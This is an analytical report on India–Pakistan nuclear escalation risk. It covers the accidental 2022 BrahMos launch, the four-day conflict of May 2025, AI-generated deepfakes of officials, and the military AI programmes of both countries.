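On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu, a town in Punjab province. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back. A year later, the Indian government's lawyer told a court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023). The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) mentions one earlier case between nuclear-armed states, a Soviet missile that strayed into China in 1986, though commentators in India and Pakistan called the 2022 accident unprecedented.

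### Seven minutes on Pakistani radar

Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, and Air Vice Marshal Tariq Zia briefed reporters the next day. The distances in the table come from PNI's *Indian “supersonic missile” violates Pakistan air space*, and the exact times come from the Federation of American Scientists. The officers gave no time for the turn, but it can be calculated from the speed and distance.

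| Pakistan time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | Pakistani radar picks up a fast object near Sirsa, 104 km inside India, heading southwest |
| About 18:45 | After 70 to 80 km, the object turns northwest towards Pakistan |
| 18:46:45 | It crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes near Mian Channu, 124 km inside Pakistan |

The missile flew at 40,000 feet and 2.5 to 3 times the speed of sound. It first seemed bound for the Mahajan firing range in Rajasthan, so a radar operator could reasonably have taken it for an Indian test. After it turned, Pakistani officers had about five minutes until impact. According to Dawn (2022), Zia said that two air routes were in use and that airliners were flying at 35,000 to 42,000 feet. India had issued no warning to pilots because it had not planned a launch.

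Sources disagree about how far the missile flew. Kadidal and Gairola's *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan* puts the total at about 200 km, but at the speed Zia gave, the missile would have flown roughly 300 to 360 km in the 6 minutes 46 seconds that Pakistan tracked it. The Pakistani figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Covering 124 km in 3 minutes 44 seconds means an average of about 2,000 km/h, a little under Mach 2 at that height, so either the missile slowed down or one of the numbers is wrong.

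The two countries also disagree about where the flight began. Indian officials said that the missile came from near Ambala, about 175 km from where Pakistani radar picked it up. The Federation of American Scientists considers this more likely, because India has a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. Pakistan's Foreign Office named a third place, Suratgarh, in its formal protest, *Pakistan registers strong protest over unprovoked violation of its airspace* (Press Information Department, 2022). If the missile came from near Ambala, it had been in the air for three or four minutes before Pakistan noticed it, and Iftikhar was wrong to say that the air force had followed it from its point of origin.

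Early Pakistani news reports were confused. Some said a private aircraft had crashed, and *PAF shot down 'flying object' from India* (Ur Rehman, 2022) wrongly reported that the air force had shot the object down.

### The BrahMos missile

India did not name the missile until August, although outside analysts had matched its speed, range and debris to BrahMos within days. India and Russia developed BrahMos together, and India can launch it from land, ships or aircraft. It cruises at about Mach 2.8 on a ramjet, an engine that uses the missile's own speed to compress incoming air. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) gives its range as 300 to 500 km. India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan in May 2025.

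BrahMos is probably a conventional missile. US Air Force intelligence lists it as conventional, and the Federation of American Scientists knows of no public evidence that it can carry a nuclear warhead. But Pakistani officials and writers routinely call it nuclear-capable, and many Indian news outlets do too. During a flight, Pakistani officers' beliefs matter more than American analysts' conclusions, and the officers could not have been sure that evening which missile they were tracking. A day later they still called it "an unknown missile".

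India had no way to stop the missile after launch, because BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism. Rajeshwari Rajagopalan of the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi told The Wire that this was hard to believe. It is less surprising for a weapon meant for combat, since an enemy who learned the destruct signal could use it to bring the missile down. This is the always/never problem again, because a mechanism that would have prevented the crash in Pakistan could make the missile fail in war.

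Pakistan probably could not have stopped the missile. Its longest-range air defence system, the Chinese HQ-9/P, can intercept cruise missiles only within about 25 km, according to experts cited by The Wire. A BrahMos covers that distance in about half a minute. Ul Haque (2022), a retired Pakistani major general, wrote in *India’s ‘errant’ missile and Aman Ki Asha* that neither country can intercept such missiles because the distances are too short.

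### India's changing explanation

India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors general of military operations, and Iftikhar said that nobody in India had used it to report the launch. Unnamed Indian officials later claimed that India had told the "relevant Pakistani authorities". They did not say whom India had told or when, and the Indian government never publicly contradicted Iftikhar.

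The Indian Defence Ministry did not admit to an accidental firing until 11 March, after Pakistan had publicised the crash. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) reports that the ministry called the incident "deeply regrettable" and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. On 15 March the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Parliament that the missile system was very reliable and that the government was reviewing its procedures for operations, maintenance and inspection, according to Rediff (2022). He did not mention a malfunction, which Indian officers who spoke to The Wire took as a hint that someone had made a mistake.

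India had a commercial reason to prefer human error as the explanation. In January 2022 it had signed a $375 million contract to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines, its first major weapons export. When Manila asked about the accident, the inquiry was still under way, but the Indian ambassador replied that there was "no technical issue" as far as India could tell. Even so, everything that has since come out in court points to human error.

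On 23 August 2022 the Indian Air Force announced that three officers had caused the launch by deviating from standard operating procedures, and that the government had dismissed them. This contradicts the ministry's first statement. Kadidal (2022) reports both accounts in *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*. According to The Tribune, an air vice marshal led the court of inquiry, which heard 16 witnesses. The government has not published the court's report.

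More is known only because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, an engineering officer, petitioned the Delhi High Court in March 2023 to overturn his dismissal. The court refused to suspend the dismissal while the case was pending (*Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India*, 2023). Two years later, neither side had filed its written submissions, and the court postponed the case until September 2025 (*Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India*, 2025).

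### The connectors and the launch command

The Air Force gave its fullest explanation in its reply to Sharma's petition, which The Economic Times reported in March 2024. A road convoy was due to move a launcher as part of an inspection. Combat connectors link each missile to the launcher's controls through a junction box, and procedures dating from March 2021 required the convoy commander to make sure that they were all detached before the move. He did not, and the missile "remained connected to the junction box".

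The Air Force's account to the court indicates that somebody gave a launch command and that the connectors alone did not launch the missile. In a passage that Kazmi quotes, the Air Force said the combat crew knew about the connectors and still failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching Combat Missile". Indian defence sources had said in 2022 that firing a BrahMos also required getting past mechanical and software locks and entering launch codes.

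Sharma's account is harsher on his superiors. He says that an air commodore and a squadron leader overrode safety pop-ups and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The Air Force replies that the air commodore was not responsible for the unit's operations, and that Sharma was inside the launcher and watched the events. In a later filing, described in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), Sharma says that the procedures did not make clear who should detach the connectors after a missile's health check. He adds that the commanding officer had briefed the crew on a one-missile mission, and that someone then demonstrated an altered three-missile mission to the air commodore.

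The officers were most likely showing a senior visitor how they would launch a missile, and whoever gave the final command did not expect one to leave. They could presumably have gone through the same steps safely if the missile's connectors had been detached. Both sides in the court case have an interest in blaming the other, but they agree that the missile was connected to the launcher when it should not have been, and that people in the cabin continued with the procedure. If the connectors of all three missiles were attached, India may have come close to firing three.

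Like the Srinagar base with its switched-off transponders, the BrahMos unit had the protection it needed but did not use it. People controlled the launcher throughout, and if Sharma is right, the software correctly warned them of the danger. A rule that only a person may order a launch would not have prevented the accident.

### The argument that India fired on purpose

Pakistan first asked India to investigate and share the results, and soon afterwards demanded a joint inquiry, which India never agreed to. When India announced the dismissals, Pakistan's Foreign Office called India's measures "totally unsatisfactory, deficient and inadequate" and accused India of using individual error to hide weaknesses in its whole system of control. It also complained that India had not explained why it took so long to admit the launch.

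Several Pakistani experts say the launch was no accident. Ul Haque argued within days that India was testing Pakistan's air defences, since a crew must load a route and target into a cruise missile and pass repeated checks before firing. The missile came down about 60 km short of the Shorkot air base. In September 2022 Khalid Kidwai, the adviser to Pakistan's National Command Authority, said nobody could have launched a nuclear-capable missile without political clearance "at the highest level" and days or weeks of planning. *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* (Ul Hassan, 2024) reports his remarks and adds that a government that had really made a mistake would have warned Pakistan at once. Kazmi thinks the court filings weaken India's position because they describe a connected "live weapon" with a route already loaded.

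The route loaded into the missile is the strongest of these points, but an accident would explain it too. Indian defence sources said that the missile followed its wartime path, but that "certain factors", which they did not specify, kept any real target out of danger. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the missile held its wartime waypoints but no final target, much as some nuclear-armed states aim their missiles at the open ocean in peacetime. Kidwai's point about political clearance applies to nuclear weapons, and BrahMos is probably not one. The court filings concern whether an ordinary air force unit followed its own procedures.

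A deliberate test would also have been a strange choice for India. The launch gave Pakistan, and perhaps China through Pakistan, the wreckage of a missile whose workings India wanted to keep secret. It also put the Philippine contract at risk less than six weeks after the signing. India then dismissed three officers, which gave at least one of them a reason to tell everything he knew. Sharma would gain a lot by showing that he took part in an approved operation, but in the filings that journalists have reported, he accuses his superiors only of ignoring warnings.

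The launch was almost certainly an accident. Kazmi would call it "inadvertent", meaning careless, which describes the handling well enough. Pakistan's complaint about the wider system is much stronger than its experts' case for a deliberate launch. Unclear procedures and an inspection that turned into a live firing are organisational faults that dismissing three officers does not fix. The government dismissed them without a court martial, and Ul Hassan quotes the Air Force as saying that formally notifying them would have exposed secret matters. Secrecy about a missile's design is normal, but it also means that Pakistan has only India's word that the unit now works differently.

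### Why Pakistan did not retaliate

Iftikhar said that Pakistan, as a responsible nation, would not escalate. He also said that his forces had seen no sensitive installation on the missile's path, and that Pakistan follows different procedures in peacetime than during war or escalation.

Radar does not show whether a missile is armed, so the lack of a warhead explains Pakistan's response only after the crash. During the seven-minute flight, the reassuring facts were that only one missile was coming and that the two countries were not in a crisis. India had no evident reason to attack with a single missile at such a time. Once it had come down without exploding, officers could collect the debris and take their time. By the next day Iftikhar was able to call it "certainly unarmed". Nobody had died, so the Pakistani government was under much less pressure to retaliate than India's had been after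 the Pulwama bombing.

As a precaution, Pakistan's air defence centre halted all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and put front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert, according to press reports that the Federation of American Scientists cites. The bases stayed on alert until the afternoon of 14 March, three days after India admitted the accident. India's explanation, which came two days late, evidently did not reassure Pakistan at once.

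### The same seven minutes in a crisis

Suppose an Indian crew had made the same mistake on the evening of 27 February 2019, when Pakistani leaders reportedly believed India was threatening to fire six missiles.

If the same missile had been fired in 2019, Pakistani radar would have picked up a fast object near Sirsa at 18:43. An operator in 2022 could have taken it for a test, but one in 2019 would have been told to expect missiles. The object would have turned towards Pakistan at 18:45 and crossed the border at 18:46:45. The air force would not have known its type, warhead or target, though its line of flight led towards an air base. Commanders might have ordered aircraft off the ground to save them, and Indian radar crews would then have seen Pakistani jets taking off all along the border.

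The missile hit a wall in Mian Channu at 18:50 and did not explode. Had it landed during the February 2019 crisis, when India had reportedly threatened to fire six missiles at Pakistan, Pakistani officers could have taken it for a dud or for the first of the six. Pakistan had reportedly promised to fire three missiles for each Indian one. A leader who had made that promise would have found it hard to wait a day for experts to examine the debris, and harder still if the missile had hit a crowded house.

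Three Pakistani missiles would then be flying toward India, possibly before anyone in Delhi knew that India had fired first. The Indian crew would have to report its mistake up the chain of command within minutes, but officers who expect to be dismissed have a reason to hesitate. An Indian prime minister who had not received that report would see the Pakistani salvo as an unprovoked attack, and possibly as a nuclear one if some of the missiles were dual-capable.

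Neither side would be likely to use nuclear weapons in the first seven minutes. Ul Hassan argues that Pakistan could have chosen to "launch on warning", firing as soon as it detected an incoming attack. Kazmi raises the same possibility but doubts that it is feasible over such short distances. With warheads stored apart from missiles, it would be physically impossible in that time. The danger would come in the following hours, when both governments might start taking warheads out of storage, each convinced that the other had begun the war. If Pakistan came to keep some missiles armed in response to India's canister-stored missiles and submarines, the delay from fitting warheads would shrink or disappear.

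Faster or more accurate warning software would not have helped Pakistan in this case, because an Indian missile really was heading into the country. A perfect system would have reported it, perhaps a minute or two sooner, but could not have shown that the launch was an accident. Only India could have told Pakistan that, and if the accident had happened on the night of the nuclear alarm that Pompeo described, Pakistan would have had to believe India in the middle of that alarm.

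## The four-day conflict of May 2025

From 7 to 10 May 2025, India and Pakistan fought with missiles, drones and artillery in their most serious clash in decades. India struck air bases across Pakistan, one of them close to the offices that run Pakistan's nuclear forces, and an Indian drone seems to have come down on hills linked to the nuclear programme. The fullest early account is Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025). Clary wrote it within three weeks of the ceasefire and expected it to need corrections because both governments had made claims that outsiders could not check.

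### From Pahalgam to the first strikes

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Survivors said the attackers singled out Hindu men. India accused Pakistan of orchestrating the attack, but Pakistan denies this and calls the attack a false flag operation, according to BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026). India released little evidence tying Pakistan to the Resistance Front, the group it blamed, but most foreign governments accepted its conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers the two countries share, and Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war.

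Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites in what it called Operation Sindoor. Five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Punjab, Pakistan's political and military heartland. Two of the Punjab targets, Muridke and Bahawalpur, had decades-old links to the militant groups Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. India had not attacked so deep into Punjab since the 1971 war. It avoided Pakistani military targets and described the strikes as "non-escalatory". India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts this because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had been emptying likely targets. Pakistani authorities reported at least 31 dead, according to Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking site.

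Within hours Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. It claims six, but Clary found evidence for up to four, and NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* lists a Rafale, a Mirage, a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi-30. General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, conceded at the end of May that India had lost aircraft but gave no number. India's restraint may have contributed to the losses. Its pilots attacked without first suppressing Pakistan's air defences, because doing so would have meant killing Pakistani soldiers. An air force that learns from this will want to hit the air defences first, and the next conflict would then begin with attacks on military targets.

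### Two nights of drones

India said Pakistan launched drones and missiles at 15 places in northern and western India on the night of 7–8 May. India responded in the morning with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, loitering munitions that circle an area searching for a target such as a working radar and then dive into it. India said it had knocked out an air defence radar in Lahore. Pakistan sent a larger wave the next night, which India's defence ministry put at 300 to 400 drones over 36 locations. The drones did little damage. Indian press reports described most of them as cheap and basic, and Pakistan may have sent them to clutter Indian radar screens and locate air defences.

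India called its reply proportionate, "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan's military denied having sent any drones, so to the Pakistani public, the Indian drones over Karachi and Lahore, the country's two largest cities, were fresh aggression. Clary reports that some members of the Pakistani elite complained in private that their government should have hit back the night before. By hiding its own attack, Pakistan's military had increased the public pressure on itself to escalate.

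India's strikes on Pakistani radars carried their own risk, because each loss left Pakistan slightly less able to detect further attacks. India had ordinary military reasons for hitting the radars, but if Pakistan also relies on any of them to watch for a nuclear attack, the strikes were a case of entanglement between conventional and nuclear systems.

### The night of 9–10 May and the ceasefire

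The fighting then moved from drones to missiles and air bases. The table uses Pakistan time, which is half an hour behind India's. The last two times come from India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, who announced the ceasefire that evening. The other times come from the Stimson Center paper.

| Pakistan time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, about 21:00 | US Vice President JD Vance phones Modi to warn of a high probability of "dramatic escalation" |
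| Soon after 23:30 | India intercepts an object near Sirsa, reportedly a Pakistani Fatah-II ballistic missile |
| 10 May, after 01:10 | India detects "high-speed missile attacks" on air bases in Indian Punjab |
| 01:45 | Pakistan's military spokesman says India has fired six missiles, all of which landed in India |
| About 02:30 | India strikes Nur Khan air base |
| 15:05 | Pakistan's director general of military operations phones his Indian counterpart |
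| 16:30 | Both sides are due to stop firing |

India says it hit eleven sites that night: seven air bases, a drone and command site, and three radar stations. Satellite images confirm damage at most of the bases, including cratered runways and broken hangars, but not enough to put any base out of action. Pakistan called its attack Operation Bunyan-um-Marsoos and says it struck 26 military targets. It used Fatah-I and Fatah-II missiles, the first time it had fired conventional ballistic missiles at India. India admitted limited damage at four bases. No image has shown serious damage to any of them, so most of the missiles probably missed or were intercepted by Indian air defences.

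The two countries disagree about who moved first from drones to missiles that night. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that the attack on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate". If the Indian times are right, Pakistan had started firing missiles more than an hour before that attack. Nobody has found evidence for the six Indian missiles that Pakistan's spokesman described. Clary suggests that Pakistan either invented them as a pretext or misread signs that India was about to attack. A misreading would be more worrying, because Pakistan's military would have announced an Indian missile attack 45 minutes before a real one arrived.

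The two directors general of military operations agreed to the ceasefire over their hotline. That line had reportedly been disrupted at critical moments, according to the Indian commentator Sushant Singh in Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world’s likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026). President Trump announced the agreement before either government did and said the United States had mediated it. Pakistan credits him, but India maintains that the two sides worked it out directly.

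American officials had changed their minds about the conflict in a single day. On 8 May Vance called it "fundamentally none of our business". By the next morning in Washington, CNN reported, the administration had received "alarming intelligence", and Vance called Modi around noon. *The New York Times* linked the American alarm to the escalation that night, but on CNN's timeline the alarm came several hours before India struck Nur Khan. US officials have not said what the intelligence showed. Clary thinks it may have shown preparations to fire ballistic missiles, but doubts that conventional missiles alone would have changed American policy so abruptly. He also raises the possibility of a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

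The Indian account of the disputed American role is accurate about the last step, since two generals did settle the ceasefire by phone, but it leaves out the pressure that came before the call. Clary concludes that the United States played a major part, especially in the final hours, and was more effective than any other outside government. As in 2019, India and Pakistan relied on a third government to carry messages between them, though this time that government initially said it would stay out.

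By the governments' counts, 51 people died in Pakistan, including 11 military personnel, and 21 civilians and five soldiers died in India. Shelling along the Line of Control killed more than 50 people across both sides, plausibly the majority of the dead.

### Nur Khan and the National Command Authority

Nur Khan lies in Chaklala, a military district of Rawalpindi, next to the capital. The Strategic Plans Division, which does the daily work of Pakistan's nuclear command, is based in the same district, just over a mile from the base according to Reuters. An official who visited the base the day after the strike said it had destroyed two roofs and hit the hangar of a refuelling plane, which was in the air at the time. An Indian officer said India had hit an operations command centre.

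India knew that the Chaklala air base was near Islamabad and a nuclear headquarters when it chose to strike it. When Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, named the base at a press conference, he added, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad." Clary points out that striking within a few kilometres of a nuclear headquarters is very different from trying to hit it, and nothing suggests that India tried.

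At half past two in the morning, an officer in Rawalpindi could not have told from a missile's flight path whether it was heading for a hangar or for the nuclear planners. A missile as fast as BrahMos covers a mile in about two seconds, so the target would have become clear only when it hit. The first explosion would not have shown where the next missile would land either. Indian media reported that Indian intelligence had intercepted messages suggesting Pakistan feared further strikes on its command system. Such a fear makes it more tempting to delegate launch authority in advance.

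Later that morning Pakistan's military said that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. Within hours the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said on television that no meeting had taken place and that none was scheduled. Reuters carried both statements. Pakistan may have meant the announcement mainly for Washington, since there is evidence that it made nuclear moves in some earlier crises for the Americans to see. The military and the minister may also have failed to coordinate. Analysts in Delhi had to work out which statement to believe on the morning after Indian missiles had landed near the Authority's secretariat. A meeting would not have shown that Pakistan intended to use nuclear weapons, because the Authority would also make any decision not to use them.

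### What hit the Kirana Hills

Rumours soon spread that India had bombed the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha air base. Pakistan tested bomb designs there in the 1980s without a nuclear explosion, and some analysts suspect that it stores nuclear weapons in the area. According to Scroll's *No radiation leak at any Pakistan nuclear facility, says global atomic agency*, Bharti denied the rumour on 12 May, saying "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there," and thanked the reporter for telling him that the hills housed a nuclear installation. The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, then said that, based on the information it had, no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. Clary found almost no evidence of a strike, and at least one circulating video came from another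 conflict.

In August 2026 Chauhan, by then retired, gave a different account. He said India had sent many loitering munitions to Sargodha before it struck the air bases. According to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026), one of them searched for radars, found none, ran low on fuel and came down on the hills, about 10 km from Sargodha. Chauhan seems to have been less certain than that headline. Sharma (2026), in *Kirana Hills Strike*, reports him as saying that the munition "may have" hit the hills, and NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) calls it only "likely" a Harop.

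Chauhan's account fits the IAEA's statement, because a Harop's small warhead exploding on a bare hillside would release no radiation. His account is harder to reconcile with Bharti's denial. Chauhan said that Bharti had "rightly clarified that we did not target Kirana Hills", but Bharti had also said that India did not hit them. Pakistan could see where the drone landed but not what India had targeted. Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026) pointed to another contradiction, since Chauhan described the hills as "where their nuclear facilities are".

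Some Indians still see the hit as deliberate, or at least useful. In Prokerala's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026), Dhruv Katoch, a retired major general, said that it was very accurate whatever India had intended, and that the United States took the conflict seriously only afterwards. The timing may not support his second claim, because Global Southasia dates the impact to 10 May, by which time Vance had already called Modi. Chauhan gave no date, so an earlier impact remains possible.

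An accident is the more likely explanation, because a single small drone would have been a poor weapon against anything stored inside a mountain. Even an accident raises the risk of inadvertent war. If Indian commanders did not know where their drone had come down, they could not have reassured Pakistan about it that night. India then took fifteen months to say publicly what had probably happened.

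### Forged videos, documents and recordings

False videos and images spread quickly on both sides. Fact-checkers interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* said that Pakistani accounts began posting false videos of air strikes in the early hours of 7 May, and that a flood from the Indian side followed the next day. Much of this material was old footage with new captions. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) also found doctored videos and fabricated images of destroyed infrastructure. Of 437 misleading posts on X that the centre examined, only 73 carried a correction from other users, according to Tech Policy Press's *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*.

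Several fakes used AI to put words into the mouths of real officials:

- Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, exposed the video on 9 May, but some news outlets had already reported it as real and later deleted their stories, as Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* showed.
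- Prime Minister Sharif appeared to concede defeat. Soch Fact Check traced the pictures to his real speech of 7 May and noticed that the voice mispronounced common Urdu words. The post it examined had only about 2,500 views, though copies circulated on Facebook.
- Jaishankar, the Indian foreign minister, appeared to apologise for the Indian strikes in a clip that Pakistani accounts shared widely, according to Republic World (2025).

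These forgeries aimed at public morale. They could have put pressure on leaders, but either government could have learned what the other's prime minister had said in parliament without relying on a video on X. Fakes about nuclear matters are harder to check. After the ceasefire, a forged Pakistani "Radiological Safety Bulletin" purported to confirm a radiation leak. It was full of garbled words and named a hospital that does not exist, according to Soch Fact Check. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* reports that the Indian website OpIndia still asked in an article whether the document meant India had hit a nuclear site. NewsMeter's *Army Chief Gen Dwivedi threatens to nuke Pakistan* describes another fake, which used AI-generated audio to make India's army chief appear to threaten Pakistan with nuclear attack.

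*The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) says that after the strikes of 10 May, an AI-generated recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread faster than any intelligence service could verify it, but the recording may never have existed. The paper's source is a July 2025 article in Modern Diplomacy, *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, by Adan Mirza, a doctoral student in Islamabad. Mirza does not name the commander, link to the recording, or say who posted or exposed it. There is no known earlier source, copy or fact-check of the recording.

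Mirza may have heard a clip that has since disappeared, or may have merged memories of several fakes with the genuine news about the National Command Authority. Until someone produces the recording, it should not count as evidence of AI's role in the conflict. But such a fake would have been unusually believable that morning, because Pakistan's military had just announced the Authority's meeting. Unlike a speech in parliament, a supposedly leaked order has no public original for analysts to check it against.

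### Limited war or a near miss

Many Indian officials and some outside analysts conclude that India can carry out conventional strikes on a nuclear-armed neighbour without starting a nuclear war. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* describes the conflict as an increase in India's willingness to fight below the nuclear threshold. It cites the stability-instability paradox, the theory that two states confident of avoiding nuclear war may feel freer to fight smaller wars. Substantial evidence supports this reading. No piloted aircraft crossed into the other side's airspace, ground forces did not try to take territory, and both governments made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises.

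Kazmi credits that restraint to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, as does Akram (2026) in *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia*. But Akram, a former ambassador, also thinks the conflict was more dangerous than it looked. He says dual-capable weapons and AI-assisted targeting put the two countries on an "escalation elevator" instead of a ladder. The Indian Army says it used AI-assisted targeting. Akram counts BrahMos among the dual-capable weapons, though it is probably conventional.

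Singh makes the fullest case for a near miss. Pakistan had to interpret explosions near Nur Khan and the Kirana Hills while attacks continued, and an accidental impact can look like reconnaissance, a warning or the start of a campaign against nuclear forces. According to Chauhan, the Indian military had a free hand once the campaign began and made escalation decisions under time pressure. Singh infers that politicians had little real-time oversight.

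No public evidence shows that either government prepared to use nuclear weapons, so calling the conflict "close to nuclear war" is an overstatement. But the evidence does indicate that in four days one side probably hit a suspected nuclear site unintentionally, one side announced a missile attack that had not happened, and Pakistan's government contradicted its own military about a nuclear meeting. The limited-war reading is mostly about intentions, and it is probably right that both governments wanted to keep the fighting limited, but that alone does not prevent inadvertent escalation. The good outcome of May 2025 is also only a single case. Had the same mistakes happened on a fifth or sixth day of fighting, both governments would have had fewer working radars and more deaths to avenge.

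### What each side changed afterwards

On 12 May 2025 Modi said that India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. He called this a new normal and said that Operation Sindoor was only paused. Indian officials had already said that they would treat a future terrorist attack as an act of war.

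If India applied this policy literally, a handful of gunmen could start a war between two nuclear-armed states, but it has not done so. In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. Investigators connected the suspects to Jaish-e-Mohammed, and the government called the explosion a terrorist attack, but India did not strike Pakistan. Indian leaders evidently can still choose restraint, though each time they repeat the policy in public, restraint becomes politically harder at home.

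In August 2025 Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command to operate Pakistan's conventional missiles, such as the Fatah series. According to Munir Akram, another former ambassador, Pakistan held back its nuclear-capable Babur and Shaheen missiles during the conflict to avoid unintended escalation, and it is building the new force separately for the same reason. He writes in Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026) that the force can reach all of India's military facilities. Doing so would require a much longer range than the 750 km Pakistan gave for the Fatah-IV cruise missile when it tested one in September 2025.

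Separating conventional from nuclear missiles is an improvement because it lets Pakistan answer an Indian strike without moving nuclear-capable launchers. It helps only to the extent that India can tell the two kinds apart, and on radar a Fatah may look much like a nuclear-capable missile of similar range. The new force also gives Pakistan more ways to hit Indian bases early in a war, and India would have more launchers to find and destroy.

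By late 2026 India and Pakistan had not fought again on the scale of May 2025, but they had not repaired relations either. The Indus Waters Treaty remained suspended. Modi had said that India would discuss only terrorism and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, while Pakistan said it wanted talks on every dispute. Each government told its public that it had won. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines how such competing accounts could shape the next crisis. In November 2026 Munir Akram accused India of backing attacks on Pakistan from Afghanistan, and warned that any new hostilities would most likely begin at the level the last ones had reached.

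## AI in the Indian and Pakistani armed forces

The armed forces of both countries now talk openly about artificial intelligence, and the Indian Army says AI helped aim its strikes in May 2025. Almost everything they have disclosed concerns conventional war. As of March 2026, there was no public evidence that AI had a role in how either country would decide to launch nuclear weapons. In a commentary that month for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, independent analyst Sahar Khan wrote that AI was "not yet running nuclear launch systems" in the region.

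The evidence varies considerably in quality. A named officer's description of a system at a briefing is good evidence that the system exists but weaker evidence that it works as well as he says. A military press release about an exercise shows what a force wants others to see it practising. A company announcing a contract has a commercial interest in presenting its product favourably. Outside analysts sometimes infer that a weapon contains AI from a supplier's publicity or from what another country did with the same aircraft.

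It also matters what the software does, because some uses are much closer to a nuclear decision than others.

| Type of system | What it does | How near it stands to a nuclear decision |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Predicts how missile parts will perform and flags flaws | Far away; it affects whether the weapon works |
| Surveillance | Finds guns, radars, ships or missile units in sensor data | Leaders may see its results in an intelligence briefing |
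| Battlefield advice | Combines reports on one screen and suggests targets | It shapes conventional strikes that the other side must interpret |
| Air defence | Tracks aircraft, drones and missiles and assigns weapons to them | Close to warning, because similar radars might see a nuclear attack first |
| Warning | Judges whether a nuclear attack is under way | Leaders would decide on the strength of it |
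| Launch | Selects nuclear targets or releases a weapon | It makes the decision or carries it out |

### Who runs military AI

In 2018 an Indian defence ministry task force listed nuclear warfare among the fields where AI could be useful, but gave no specifics, according to Saalman. In 2019 an executive order created the Defence AI Council, which the defence minister chairs, and the Defence AI Project Agency, which promotes the use of AI across the forces. The government also set out to improve the military's data management and to build test sites and training programmes. The ministry's long July 2022 report on its AI work covers topics from robots and cybersecurity to supply chains but does not contain the word "nuclear".

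The most significant Indian announcement of late 2026 came from the AI firm Sarvam, which said on 27 October that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, the joint staff of the three services. The agreement runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). Sarvam will build software for operations, training and decision support, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). The ministry's priorities include finding targets and combining data all the way from sensor to weapon, "with human oversight retained on operational decisions". Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) also lists research and knowledge management.

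The memorandum sets a framework and does not show that Sarvam has delivered anything. If it does, all three services will use the same underlying models, which will make it easier to share lessons, but one flaw could appear in all three at once. The agreement extends to joint organisations under the Integrated Defence Staff. The Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear weapons, also draws on all three services, but Sarvam did not mention it, and nothing public shows that the agreement covers it.

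The APLN commentary reports that the Pakistan Air Force has set up AI research centres and that the army is investing in AI for surveillance, cyber operations and drones, mainly to offset India's lead. It does not name the centres or say what they have produced.

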